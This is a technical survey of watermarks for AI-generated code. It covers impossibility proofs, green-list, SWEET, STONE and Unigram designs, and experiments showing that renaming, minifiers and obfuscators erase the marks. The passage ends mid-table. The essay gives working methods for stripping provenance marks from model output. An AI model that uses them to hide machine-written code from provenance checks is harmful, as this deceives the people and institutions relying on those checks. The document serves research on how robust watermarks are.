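The false-positive premise must hold for every program, including obfuscated ones, with the probability taken over a randomly chosen key. Developers of detectors usually measure false positives on ordinary code. A detector that flagged all obfuscated code would avoid the contradiction, but it would also wrongly flag every human-written file that a web developer had minified.

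The proof also assumes that the mark changes no output and that both the obfuscator and the detector are efficient. It applies even to marks that meet a very weak standard. Barak and colleagues call a watermarking scheme "occasional" if every efficient attacker fails noticeably often on at least one program and message, and no such scheme can coexist with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator.

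They rule out a more demanding definition without using an obfuscator. This definition requires a mark to be hard to remove from any program that an attacker could not rebuild just by running it. No scheme can meet this requirement for the programs from their main result, because an attacker can recover the unmarked source code from any marked copy. But those programs are contrived, and the result shows only that no scheme can protect every program.

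### Code that never had an unmarked version

Most provenance marks have no original program P, but this hardly affects the proof, which uses P only to construct Q. Any program that computes the same function as Q, has the same size and does not depend on the key can replace Q. A programmer with the same specification could write one and pad it to that size. The proof requires only that such a program exists, so nobody has to find it.

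The key may, however, influence what the code does as well as how it is written. A model asked for a function that averages a list might write one that returns 0 for an empty list or one that raises an error, and the key could affect which it writes. An obfuscator preserves either behaviour. After ideal obfuscation, a detector can therefore use only the function that the program computes and perhaps the program's size.

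The behaviour of `count_over` has no room for a mark, because the specification settles the answer for every list of numbers. Larger programs contain more open choices, such as default settings and the wording of messages. If a model writes a long help text with a token-sampling mark, the mark survives any semantics-preserving transformation, because the words on the screen are part of the program's behaviour. This is true even if the obfuscator has scrambled the text inside the file. To check for the mark, someone would have to run the program and give the detector what it prints.

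An attacker often doesn't need an obfuscator. Barak and colleagues observe that a mark is easy to remove if someone can learn the program's function exactly by running it, because they can then write a new program without using the marked code. This is true of much generated code. For example, a developer can see what `count_over` does and write it again from scratch, or have a model that doesn't mark its output do so.

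### Real obfuscators do much less

Minifying the loop version of `count_over` and the version that uses `sum` produces two visibly different results. An ideal obfuscator would have to hide that difference and every other difference between equivalent programs of equal size. Ordinary obfuscators work through a list of transformations and leave anything the list doesn't cover. SandMark's unused text constants survived Hamilton and Danicic's combined attacks for this reason. An ideal obfuscator could not have left them readable, because searching for the constant would then be an efficient way to tell the marked program from an equivalent unmarked one of equal size.

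We therefore can't use the proof to predict what ProGuard or a particular minifier will do to a mark. But if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no designer can guarantee that a mark which preserves behaviour exactly will resist all efficient attackers.

Barak and colleagues also proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, given suitably padded programs, hides differences about as well as any other obfuscator could. So if some existing tool makes marked and unmarked copies indistinguishable, the ideal one would too. An existing tool may fail where the ideal one would succeed, but an attacker rarely needs the ideal one. They only have to change whatever the detector reads, as variable renaming did with SandMark's dummy-sum marks.

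The definition also doesn't require the output to be readable. An obfuscated program may be fine for someone who just wants to run it, but it is little use to a student who has to explain their homework or a team that has to maintain the code.

### Marks that change a few answers

The proof fails if the mark changes even one output. P′ and Q then compute different functions, so the definition no longer guarantees that their obfuscated versions look alike. Barak and colleagues pointed out that the owner could then mark the program by changing its answer at one random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change.

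Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015) proved in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* that marks of this general kind can work, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and that the marked program may give wrong answers with negligible probability, too rarely for a user to notice. Their main example is the pseudorandom function, a building block of encryption that combines a secret key with an input to give an output that looks random to anyone without the key. They also cover programs that decrypt messages or produce digital signatures.

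The scheme guarantees that no efficient attacker can produce an unmarked program that still computes the pseudorandom function correctly on even a small fraction of its inputs, however they alter the marked one. Earlier proofs covered only certain ways of modifying the program. The owner keeps a secret key for adding marks and publishes another that lets anyone detect them.

These functions suit watermarking partly because they are so hard to imitate. Seeing a million outputs of a pseudorandom function doesn't help anyone predict the next one, so an attacker can't recreate the marked program by running it and studying its outputs. Later research has mostly stayed in this area. According to *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024), most watermarking schemes with provable security are for cryptographic building blocks.

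In ordinary generated code, such a mark would be a deliberate bug. A crude version for `count_over` might look like this:

```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    total = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > limit:
            total += 1
    if limit == 7301.4482:
        total += 1
    return total
```

Anyone who knows the secret limit can check for the mark by running the function with that limit and seeing whether the count is one too high. Renaming, minifying and restructuring preserve the wrong answer. But a reviewer will spot the odd branch and probably delete it as a mistake or report it as a possible back door. Hiding the branch would take strong obfuscation, which defeats the purpose of asking a model for readable code.

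The harm a wrong answer does depends on how many possible inputs the function has. If a function takes a 128-bit number and the mark changes the answer for one random input, the chance that a trillion random calls will hit it is about 3 in 10²⁷. A function that takes a day of the week has only seven inputs, so one changed answer makes it wrong one day in seven. Real inputs also aren't random, and a limit that looks obscure to the company that chose it may be a common value in some laboratory.

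Detection would also be awkward because the detector has to run the code. A snippet may depend on a missing library or database, and running code from strangers is risky. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies to functions that nobody can imitate, so it does not protect `count_over`, which is trivial to rewrite.

A model could avoid wrong answers by hiding the mark in behaviour that the user didn't specify, such as the order of tied results or the wording of an error message. But an attacker who doesn't care about the wording of an error message has no reason to preserve it.

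### Watermarks in the Sand

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, consider exactly this kind of attacker, who wants an equally good answer and doesn't mind if it differs in meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. They call a mark weak if it only has to withstand a specified set of changes. A strong mark is one that no computationally limited attacker can remove without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong marks are impossible under two assumptions about what the attacker has:

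- A quality oracle, which scores any response to the prompt from 0 to 1. In practice this could be a language model acting as a grader.
- A perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change and has at least some fixed chance of not lowering the score. For text, a small model can blank out a few words and fill the gap.

The attack is a random walk that starts from the marked response. At each step, the attacker makes a small random change and keeps it if the score is no lower than the original's. Otherwise they discard it and try another. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting point.

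That last claim needs two conditions. The walk must be irreducible, meaning that it can get from any sufficiently good response to any other without passing through a bad one, and aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't return to the same responses only at fixed intervals. The chance of ending at each response then settles to a value that depends only on the steps available. Neither oracle uses the secret key, so the final response is independent of it, and the detector flags that response only at its false-positive rate. Barak and colleagues' proof ends in much the same way, but uses the obfuscator in place of the random walk.

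The formal theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − the false-positive rate)/2, or 45% when the false-positive rate is 10%. The division by two arises because the proof assumes that the walk behaves well only when it starts from a response of at least median quality. If the assumption also holds for weaker responses, the rate can approach 90%. The number of changes the attacker has to try grows with the time the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, divided by the chance that a change preserves quality.

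Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news texts from the model Llama 2 with three different marks. They measured detection by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text's score exceeds the score expected for unmarked text. The attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant designed to withstand edits, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a mark that doesn't alter the overall distribution of the model's text. The first two averages ended slightly below 1.645, the threshold that would wrongly flag about 5% of unmarked texts, and the third ended well below it.

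Another model, GPT-4, compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1. For the texts where the attack succeeded, the average scores were between −0.09 and −0.07, slightly favouring the originals. The attacker's own model was much weaker than Llama 2. GPT-4 compared 40 texts which that model wrote by itself with marked Llama 2 texts, and rated the Llama 2 text much better every time, so checking the quality at each step of the attack was essential.

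They also tested two image watermarks, but did not test code. They argue that their assumptions are reasonable wherever marking is possible, because marking requires many good responses to choose from and an attacker can use the same freedom. A prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for either a mark or an attack. But a prompt can have many good answers without small changes leading from one to another, and the assumption that they do is less plausible for programs than for essays.

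*Disappearing Ink*, by a different group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), says that the earlier assumptions "do not directly fit code generation", because an attack on code has to preserve what the program does. For example, the variable `total` occurs three times in `count_over`, and renaming any one occurrence alone breaks the function. A walk that makes one small change at a time can still rename the variable by adding a second counter, updating both, returning the new one and then deleting the old one line by line. The function works after every step. But random word substitutions would rarely produce those steps in that order, so the walk might take impractically long.

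The quality oracle is also harder to obtain for code than for text. A grader can overlook a clumsy sentence without much harm, but one wrong comparison may make a program useless. Tests catch only the errors they cover, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

The objection shows that random word changes are a poor way to attack marks on code, but it doesn't make the marks any safer. An attacker who will accept any program that passes the tests can still ask an unmarked model for a new one. For attackers who want to keep the program's behaviour, *Disappearing Ink* replaces random word changes with reversible rewrites that preserve behaviour at every step. This removes the need for a quality oracle but requires a new assumption about how N-gram detectors respond to rewritten code.

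## Simple edits to watermarked Python functions

Most N-gram marks that researchers have tested on code build on the green-list method, which a University of Maryland group designed for ordinary text. These marks are weak in code even before anyone edits it, because a language model has few free choices when writing code. Simple edits such as renaming variables then remove much of the mark.

### How the green-list method works

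Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, adjust the scores before the draw:

1. Feed the last h tokens and a secret key into a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to pick a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list for this position. All other tokens are red.
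3. Add a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities and draw the next token as usual.

A follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), describes a mark of this kind by h, γ, δ and the function that turns the preceding tokens into a list. Step 3 multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. At that setting, if two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. Other token-sampling marks, such as Google's SynthID-Text, favour tokens in a different way.

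The detector needs the key and the model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. Unmarked text should have a green share of about γ, so the detector calculates how far the count G exceeds that in a text of T tokens:

```
z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
```

Suppose a piece of code has 300 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 110 tokens are green. Chance alone would give 75 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The surplus is 35, so z is 35/7.5, or about 4.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 4 wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A threshold of 3 would wrongly flag about 1 in 740.

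These rates assume that token colours are independent. But a given token always gets the same colour after the same h tokens, so a repetitive text can score high or low by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated run only once.

Length matters a great deal because z grows with the square root of T. A 100-token function with the same share of green tokens as the example would score only 2.7. In tests on news-style text of about 200 tokens, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts at a threshold of 4, but detection rates for code are rarely close to that.

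### How many changes the mark survives

A simplified model shows roughly how quickly edits weaken the mark. Suppose each token changes independently with probability p, and the length stays the same. A position still contributes to the surplus of green tokens only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all unchanged. Otherwise, its token is green only by chance. The expected score is then the original score times (1 − p)^(h+1).

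The table applies this to the 300-token example and to a file ten times as long with the same share of green tokens. The last column shows how many runs of h + 1 tokens remain in `count_over` after someone renames everything in it.

| Preceding tokens used (h) | Share of tokens changed before z falls below 3, 300 tokens | Same, 3,000 tokens | Runs left in `count_over` after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
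| 0 | 36% | 80% | 16 of 26 |
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 6 of 25 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 27% | 0 of 22 |

Renaming damages the mark more than the independence model predicts, because real edits do not change tokens independently. Names make up 38% of the tokens in `count_over`. If they were scattered at random, about 38% of adjacent pairs would contain no name, but only 24% are name-free, because names mostly alternate with punctuation and keywords. Some of these surviving pairs, such as `)` followed by `:`, hardly carry the mark because the language model had virtually no other likely next token. An edit that replaces a single block of code does less damage than the independence model predicts, since the runs of tokens outside the block stay intact.

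Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the effect of h "attack amplification" and recommend using only two or three preceding tokens in the basic method. However, a small h makes the green lists easier to infer. With one preceding token, an attacker who collects enough marked text can work out parts of the lists by counting which tokens follow which.

They also show that a long text can keep a high score after many edits. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, with γ = 0.5 and h = 1, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a score of 6.3. The same calculation for 100 tokens and 20 changes gives only 2.0, and many of the functions in the tests below are no longer than 100 tokens.

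Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, set h to 0. Their mark, Unigram, uses a single green list for the whole text, so changing a token can't affect the colour of the next one. They prove that this makes it twice as robust to edits as the green-list method. When ChatGPT paraphrased 200-token marked passages from one dataset, the detector still caught 87% of the Unigram texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 57% for the green-list method. However, attackers can learn one fixed list more easily than many changing ones.

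Their guarantee is that, within limits, each token edit (an insertion, deletion or replacement) lowers z by at most (1 + γ/2)/√T. That is 0.065 in the 300-token example, so z is certain to stay above 3 for up to 25 edits. But renaming one variable that occurs nine times makes at least nine edits, so three such renamings go beyond the guarantee.

### Why code has little room for a mark

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at a given position. It is zero when only one token is possible and high when many tokens are about equally likely:

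```
H = −Σ p log p
```

In `count_over`, `values` is almost certain to follow the words `for value in`. Suppose the model gives `values` a probability of 99% and the token is red. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, the model will still write `values` about 97% of the time. The mark has almost no influence there, and the position adds noise to the count.

A larger δ can force the model away from the likely token, but in code this often causes a mistake. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which the correct token after `return` was `sum`, but `sum` was red and `mean` was green, so the model wrote `mean` and broke the program. Some tokens cannot be changed at all, such as the `def` that Python requires at the start of a function definition (*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking*, 2025).

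Lee and colleagues designed a version for code called SWEET. It applies the green list only where entropy is above a threshold, and its detector ignores all other positions. To see why this helps, suppose 200 of the 300 tokens in the earlier example were forced and 50 of those were green by chance. Then the other 60 green tokens were among the 100 free ones. The surplus is 35 either way, but counting only the free tokens raises z from 4.7 to 8.1.

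SWEET was tested with the model StarCoder on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. When each mark was allowed to reduce the share of correct answers by about a tenth, SWEET's detector identified 84% of marked answers and the green-list detector 40%, both at false-positive rates below 5%. Making the green-list mark strong enough for an AUROC of 0.9 cut the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 25.3%. SWEET exceeded that AUROC with 32.6% of answers correct.

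SWEET's detector has to rerun the language model to find where entropy was high. Ideally it also has the original prompt, which someone checking a file of unknown origin rarely has. When Lee and colleagues substituted generic prompts, detection got worse but still beat the green-list method. A smaller model from the same family could be used for detection with little loss in performance.

In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) describe STONE, a watermark that chooses which tokens to mark by their kind. It skips keywords, spaces and line breaks, type names, punctuation and operators, which leaves mainly names, numbers, quoted text and comments. They found that 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected for marking on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, were syntax, where a wrong choice can break the program. On MBPP+, another set of Python problems, 57.1% of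 answers were correct both with STONE and without a mark, compared with 50.2% with SWEET. STONE's detector doesn't need the language model.

Both designs put much of the mark in names, which are the easiest part of a program to change. Lee and colleagues found that names made up 26% of the marked tokens at SWEET's lowest entropy threshold and 63% at the highest. A variable can be called almost anything, which leaves room for the watermark to influence the name but also lets anyone who edits the code replace it.

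### Five edits to HumanEval functions

Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) describe *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* as the first in-depth study of this question. They had Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B write answers to HumanEval problems, marked with either the green-list method or Unigram. A program then made random edits to the answers. It didn't use the key or any knowledge of the marking method, so these were distortive attacks, in the terms used for ownership marks.

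The program could rename a variable or other identifier, add dead code, insert a print statement, or wrap a statement in a try-catch block, which handles errors. It made either five edits of one kind or five chosen at random from all four kinds. Suresh and colleagues ran the Llama-7B test three times and averaged the results.

The functions averaged only about 100 tokens, and the detector identified fewer than 30% of them when checking one at a time. Suresh and colleagues therefore pooled three functions for each check and used a threshold of 3. The table shows the true-positive rates.

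| Edit | Green list, Llama-7B | Green list, CodeLlama-7B | Unigram, Llama-7B | Unigram, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Renaming | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Print statements | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Dead code | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Try-catch blocks | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Try-catch blocks weakened the green-list mark the most. A likely reason is that Python code inside a try block must be indented further, so wrapping a loop changes the spacing at the start of every line in it. Many tokenisers treat that spacing as a token, so the first word of each line then follows a different token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend ignoring white space when computing the green lists, which should help here.

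Two of the edits do not strictly preserve behaviour. A print statement adds output, and a try-catch block can hide an error that another part of the program relied on. Renaming and dead code are better evidence on behaviour-preserving changes, and both clearly lowered detection.

### Why Unigram did worse

Unigram did worse than the green-list method, although it should have done better because its list doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens. Suresh and colleagues don't explain this result, but two effects of using one fixed list probably contributed.

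Unigram uses a fixed list, so a green name is green everywhere. If the model picks a green name for a variable that occurs eight times, it gains eight green tokens, and renaming that variable can remove all eight. In the green-list method, a name's colour depends on what comes before it, so the same name may be green in some places and red in others, and renaming it removes less of the surplus on average than under Unigram. A proof that counts edits one by one doesn't reflect how easily a programmer can change every occurrence together.

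The inserted code was also repetitive. The dead-code statement has 15 tokens by Python's count, and 11 of them are the same in every copy. Those 11 include only eight different symbols and words, and with γ at 0.25, all eight are red for about one key in ten. With such a key, four copies would lower the score in the 300-token example from 4.7 to 2.9. If an average share of the added tokens were green, the score would fall only to 4.3. With a key that made more of them green, the score could rise.

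The false-positive rates fit this explanation. Inserting either dead code or print statements raised the rate for the green-list mark on Llama-7B from 0 to 6% and lowered Unigram's from 1% to 0. The inserted text therefore probably had more green tokens than average under the green-list key and fewer under Unigram's. The choice of key can affect the green-list method too, because it sets each token's colour from the one preceding token, so repeated pairs keep their colour. Tests with many keys would show how much of Unigram's poor result was bad luck.

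Zhao and colleagues identified repetition as a problem in unmarked text. With a fixed list, scores vary more from key to key when tokens repeat. In `count_over`, where `total` and the colon each occur three times, the variance is about 1.7 times what the z formula assumes. Longer programs repeat brackets and colons dozens of times. Zhao and colleagues also offer a detector that counts each distinct token only once, which would limit the effect of repeated dead code.

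All of this is consistent with their theorem, which only limits how far the score can fall. If a mark's score starts just above the detection threshold, a few edits can push it below while the drop stays within that limit.

### How far these results go

The models were small and are now old. Researchers usually test token-sampling marks on open models because they need access to the scores. But a newer model does not necessarily make detection easier. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the green-list mark had an AUROC of 0.507 on HumanEval+ before any edits, which is practically chance. They describe this model's probabilities as sharper, which means lower entropy.

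The percentages are hard to transfer to other settings because detection was weak before any edits. About a fifth of the pooled samples were already undetectable, and many others were probably only just above the threshold. Suresh and colleagues state a green share of 0.25 for both marks but print the green-list formula for a share of 0.5. The printed formula would give the 300-token example a score of −4.6, so the mismatch is probably a slip in the text, but it makes the green-list results harder to check.

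Longer code should withstand a few edits better. On ClassEval, where the model writes whole classes and the reference solutions average 352 tokens, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.939 for the green-list mark and 0.980 for SWEET. Five edits would also change a smaller share of a long file. But a developer's tools can rename every variable in a long file as easily as in a short one. Full obfuscators, which Zhang and colleagues tested in *Disappearing Ink*, change much more than names.

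### Tests on SWEET and STONE

Lee and colleagues tested renaming on 273 Python programs from MBPP, the problem set on which MBPP+ is based. They renamed an increasing share of the variables, using random strings of two to five characters. SWEET remained easier to detect than the other marks, but its AUROC fell to about 0.8 when every variable was renamed. They attribute the fall to names making up a large share of the high-entropy tokens. Detection also declined when they ran the programs through a commercial refactoring service, though SWEET again did better than the other marks.

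In a paper whose final version appeared in March 2026, Kim and colleagues compared STONE with SWEET on HumanEval+ after two kinds of rewriting, one by a refactoring service and one by GPT-4o, which paraphrased the code. STONE was easier to detect than SWEET after both. Paraphrasing lowered STONE's detection more than refactoring did because it changed names and expressions, where STONE puts its mark, while refactoring reorganised the code and left many names in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method could rename all the variables and delete the comments, and they leave defences against this to future work.

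In July 2026, Choi and colleagues retested STONE with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They found that the released code set the number of preceding tokens to zero, so it used one fixed green list, as Unigram does. If Kim and colleagues used the same setting for their published tests, those results apply to a fixed-list version of STONE. Choi and colleagues changed the setting to one preceding token, corrected two other errors and strengthened the mark by raising δ from the released code's default of 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, the corrected detector had an AUROC of only about 0.64.

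| Edit | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| Two variables renamed | 0.863 | 40.6% | 56.8% |
| Eight variables renamed | 0.855 | 39.5% | 55.4% |
| Comparisons reversed | 0.850 | 39.5% | 56.2% |
| Loops turned into list expressions | 0.850 | 39.6% | 56.2% |

The losses are surprisingly small for a mark that relies so heavily on names. Many HumanEval functions probably have fewer than eight variables to rename, which would explain why renaming eight did hardly more damage than renaming four (AUROC 0.855 against 0.856). Choi and colleagues' eight kinds of structural change gave almost identical results, even though some of the constructs they target are rare in short functions. This suggests that a step common to all eight tests, such as converting the code to a syntax tree and back, may have caused most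 of the loss. I therefore don't take these figures as evidence that STONE can withstand thorough renaming.

More importantly, the detector missed 57% of watermarked programs before any edits, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the short length of the solutions.

Text around the code can make a mark look stronger than it is. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested four marks on HumanEval answers from the model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b, first on the full answers and then on the code alone. The paper calls the second case a comment removal attack, but in its printed example the deleted text is an explanatory paragraph after the function.

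| Mark | Full answer detected | Code alone detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 17% |
| SWEET | 87% | 16% |
| EWD, which gives high-entropy tokens more weight | 87% | 21% |
| Code Acrostic, Lin and colleagues' own mark | 85% | 35% |

Code Acrostic marks only the tokens that follow certain cue words, which Lin and colleagues select because many different tokens can come after them. It kept more of its signal than the other marks, but its detector still missed about two thirds of the samples once the prose was removed. Lin and colleagues used the same z threshold for all four marks and did not report its false-positive rate, so the drop within each row is more informative than the exact percentages. Most of SWEET's detectable signal was in the explanation, which is lost when a developer copies only the function into a project.

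## Obfuscators applied to watermarked Python and JavaScript

Suresh and colleagues tested edits that changed a function in five places, whereas obfuscators and minifiers rewrite a whole file in one pass. Developers already use these tools to protect or shrink their software. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies four of them to code with token-sampling marks. A 2026 revision adds a randomised obfuscator, larger programming tasks and a fourth mark. In nearly all of the 1,280 main results, the detector did little better than guessing once a tool had rewritten the code. The paper also proves that, under one assumption, enough obfuscation defeats any N-gram mark.

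### A random walk between equivalent programs

Each point in a graph represents a program that does what a given prompt asked for. A link joins two points if one small rewrite, such as renaming a variable or deleting a comment, turns the first program into the second. The attacker starts at the marked program, lists the possible rewrites, applies one at random and repeats. This process is a Markov chain because each step depends only on the current program.

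The proof needs three things from the rewrites:

- Each one has an inverse. Someone can delete a comment and later put it back, for example. It doesn't matter if the chance of restoring exactly the same comment is tiny, as long as it isn't zero.
- Doing nothing is always one of the options.
- The walk can reach only a finite number of programs, so dead code cannot pile up without limit.

Every rewrite has an inverse, so the attacker can get from any program they have reached to any other by undoing their rewrites back to the original program and then applying different ones. The programs therefore fall into separate sets, and no sequence of rewrites leads from one set to another. The loop version of `count_over` and the version that uses `sum` belong to the same set only if the rules can turn one into the other.

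Within a set, the chance of being at each program settles to a value that doesn't depend on where the walk began. *Watermarks in the Sand* had to assume this, but here it follows from the rules.

Four versions of `count_over` are enough to show this. They differ only in whether the counter is named `total` or `hits` and whether the comment is present. At each step the attacker switches the name, removes or restores the comment, or does nothing, each with probability one third. The table shows where this random walk is likely to be if it starts from the original.

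| Steps | `total`, comment | `total`, no comment | `hits`, comment | `hits`, no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

After four steps, the result gives almost no clue to which version came first. If every step had to change the program, the walk would be at the first or last program after an even number of steps and at one of the middle two after an odd number, so the probabilities would never settle.

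### Distribution consistency

A mark can survive even when the starting program can no longer be identified. If the mark is in the choice between `total += 1` and `total = total + 1`, neither rewrite in the example affects it. All four programs therefore carry the mark, and the detector flags them all, however many times the rewrites are applied.

Suppose the detector reads only N-grams and flags just one of the four programs, the original. After a long walk, it flags the result 25% of the time. The mark is completely removed only if the detector also flags 25% of unmarked code. Real detectors have much lower false-positive rates, such as 1%. The smallest nonzero share of four programs is 25%, so the argument needs very large sets to match those rates.

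Zhang, Li and colleagues call the property they need distribution consistency. It means that the detector's results have the same distribution within each set as they have over code in general. If ε is the false-positive rate and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the sets, then:

```
Pr[ Detect(c) = 1 | c drawn from Φⱼ ]  =  ε     for every set Φⱼ
```

The last step of the proof uses this. Let pⱼ be the chance that the marked program starts in the set Φⱼ, and let qⱼ be the chance that the detector flags the program at the end of a long walk through Φⱼ.

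```
miss rate  =  1 − Σ pⱼqⱼ  =  1 − ε Σ pⱼ  =  1 − ε
```

By consistency, we can replace every qⱼ in the second expression with ε, which gives the third. The final result follows because the probabilities pⱼ add up to 1. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the detector misses 99% of marked programs, so it flags marked code no more often than unmarked code.

A low overall false-positive rate would not guarantee that the attack works. Suppose the detector flags every program in one of 100 equally sized sets and none in the others. Its false-positive rate is 1%, but if the watermarked model wrote only programs from that set, the detector would flag them all, and no amount of walking would help the attacker.

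Zhang, Li and colleagues prove most of the argument: the programs fall into separate sets, the walk loses all trace of its starting point within its set, and the miss rate follows if consistency holds. They also prove a version for walks that stop early. In the example with 1% false positives, the miss rate is at least 97% if the probabilities are within 2 percentage points of their final values, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event).

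They assume that someone can write a set of rewrites for which consistency holds. It doesn't hold for every set, since the mark stays if the only rewrite is to do nothing. They expect it to hold for good obfuscators because renaming, altering constants and rearranging expressions change most N-grams, and an N-gram detector doesn't use what stays the same, such as the algorithm and the overall flow of the program.

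That is plausible, but the assumption comes close to stating what the theorem is supposed to show, which is that nothing the detector can use survives the rewriting. The experiments are therefore the more important part of the paper.

The theory also does not establish how many steps are enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate that the number of steps needed grows no faster than the cube of the code's length, under simplifying assumptions that they say may not apply to every set of rewrites. An attacker can split a long file into segments and transform each separately, so the total work grows only in proportion to the file's length.

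### Three marks and four tools

The experiments used three watermarks: the green-list method; SWEET, which marks only the less predictable tokens; and Google's SynthID-Text. In all three, the four preceding tokens normally determined how each token was treated. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Base wrote answers to two sets of short problems in Python and two in JavaScript.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tried 15 settings of the green-list method, 60 of SWEET and 5 of SynthID-Text on each combination of model and problem set. They then ran the Python code through Python-Minifier and PyMinifier, and the JavaScript code through JS Obfuscator and UglifyJS, which gave 320 results for each tool.

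They measured quality by Pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated answer passes the tests. Before obfuscation, the best settings made the marks easy to detect with a moderate loss of quality. One strong green-list setting reached an AUROC of 0.97 with Llama while keeping 84% of the unmarked model's Pass@1. SynthID-Text changed Pass@1 by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average, but how easily its marks could be detected depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Its average AUROC rose from 0.56 at the lowest temperature to 0.91 at the highest. Developers often use low temperatures for code because the answers are more likely to be correct.

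After obfuscation, the differences between marks and settings hardly mattered.

| Tool | Language | Results with an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Python-Minifier | Python | 320 of 320 |
| PyMinifier | Python | 312 of 320 |
| JS Obfuscator | JavaScript | 320 of 320 |
| UglifyJS | JavaScript | 319 of 320 |

All nine exceptions came from settings that kept at most 80% of the unmarked Pass@1. The paper's abstract correctly states that at least one attack for each language left every AUROC below 0.6. Python-Minifier did so for Python, and JS Obfuscator did so for JavaScript. A reduced version of the randomised obfuscator left two settings at 0.61 and 0.64, so the introduction's broader statement that no score exceeded 0.6 is not true of every attack in the paper.

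PyMinifier only makes code compact, without disguising it, and it removed slightly less of the signal than the others. Compacting is usually enough, which is unsurprising because these marks depend on runs of five tokens. Minifying `count_over` leaves none of its four-token runs intact.

The tools rarely broke anything that the tests could detect. Every program that passed its tests still passed after being transformed by Python-Minifier, JS Obfuscator or UglifyJS. PyMinifier caused failures in 0.21% of cases. The failures that Zhang, Li and colleagues inspected all came from one bug, which turned a one-item tuple, such as `(5,)`, into the item itself, `(5)`.

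### A randomised obfuscator

The theorem about random walks doesn't directly cover ordinary tools such as minifiers, which usually produce the same result when given the same file twice. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore built a Python obfuscator that follows the theory. It takes 100 random steps, can leave the program unchanged at any step, and keeps the program's length within a fixed range of 2,000 characters. Most of its rewrites come from Python-Minifier. The others insert opaque predicates or flatten the control flow, replacing the program's loops and branches with a central dispatcher that selects which block runs next.

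The test covered 11,118 programs from the 43 Python settings that had an AUROC above 0.8 and kept more than 80% of the unmarked Pass@1. Every program that had passed its tests still passed them afterwards. The table gives the average AUROC after each attack.

| Mark | Settings | Python-Minifier | Random walk | Random walk without the two advanced rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 13 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.529 |
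| SWEET | 24 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.525 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.544 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.8 means that marked programs score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than unmarked ones on average. The random walk's overall average AUROC of 0.512 corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. The walk did no better than the minifier, so an attacker gains nothing here from the extra randomness or from making the code even harder to read.

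### Testing the assumption

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same obfuscator to test distribution consistency directly. They took 1,620 marked Python programs that passed their tests and had z-scores above 4, with an average of 5.9. They ran 30 separate walks from each program, then used the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a sample fits a given distribution, to compare the 30 final scores with the normal curve expected for unmarked code.

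| Mark | Sets tested | Sets consistent with unmarked code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 700 | 678 | 96.86% |
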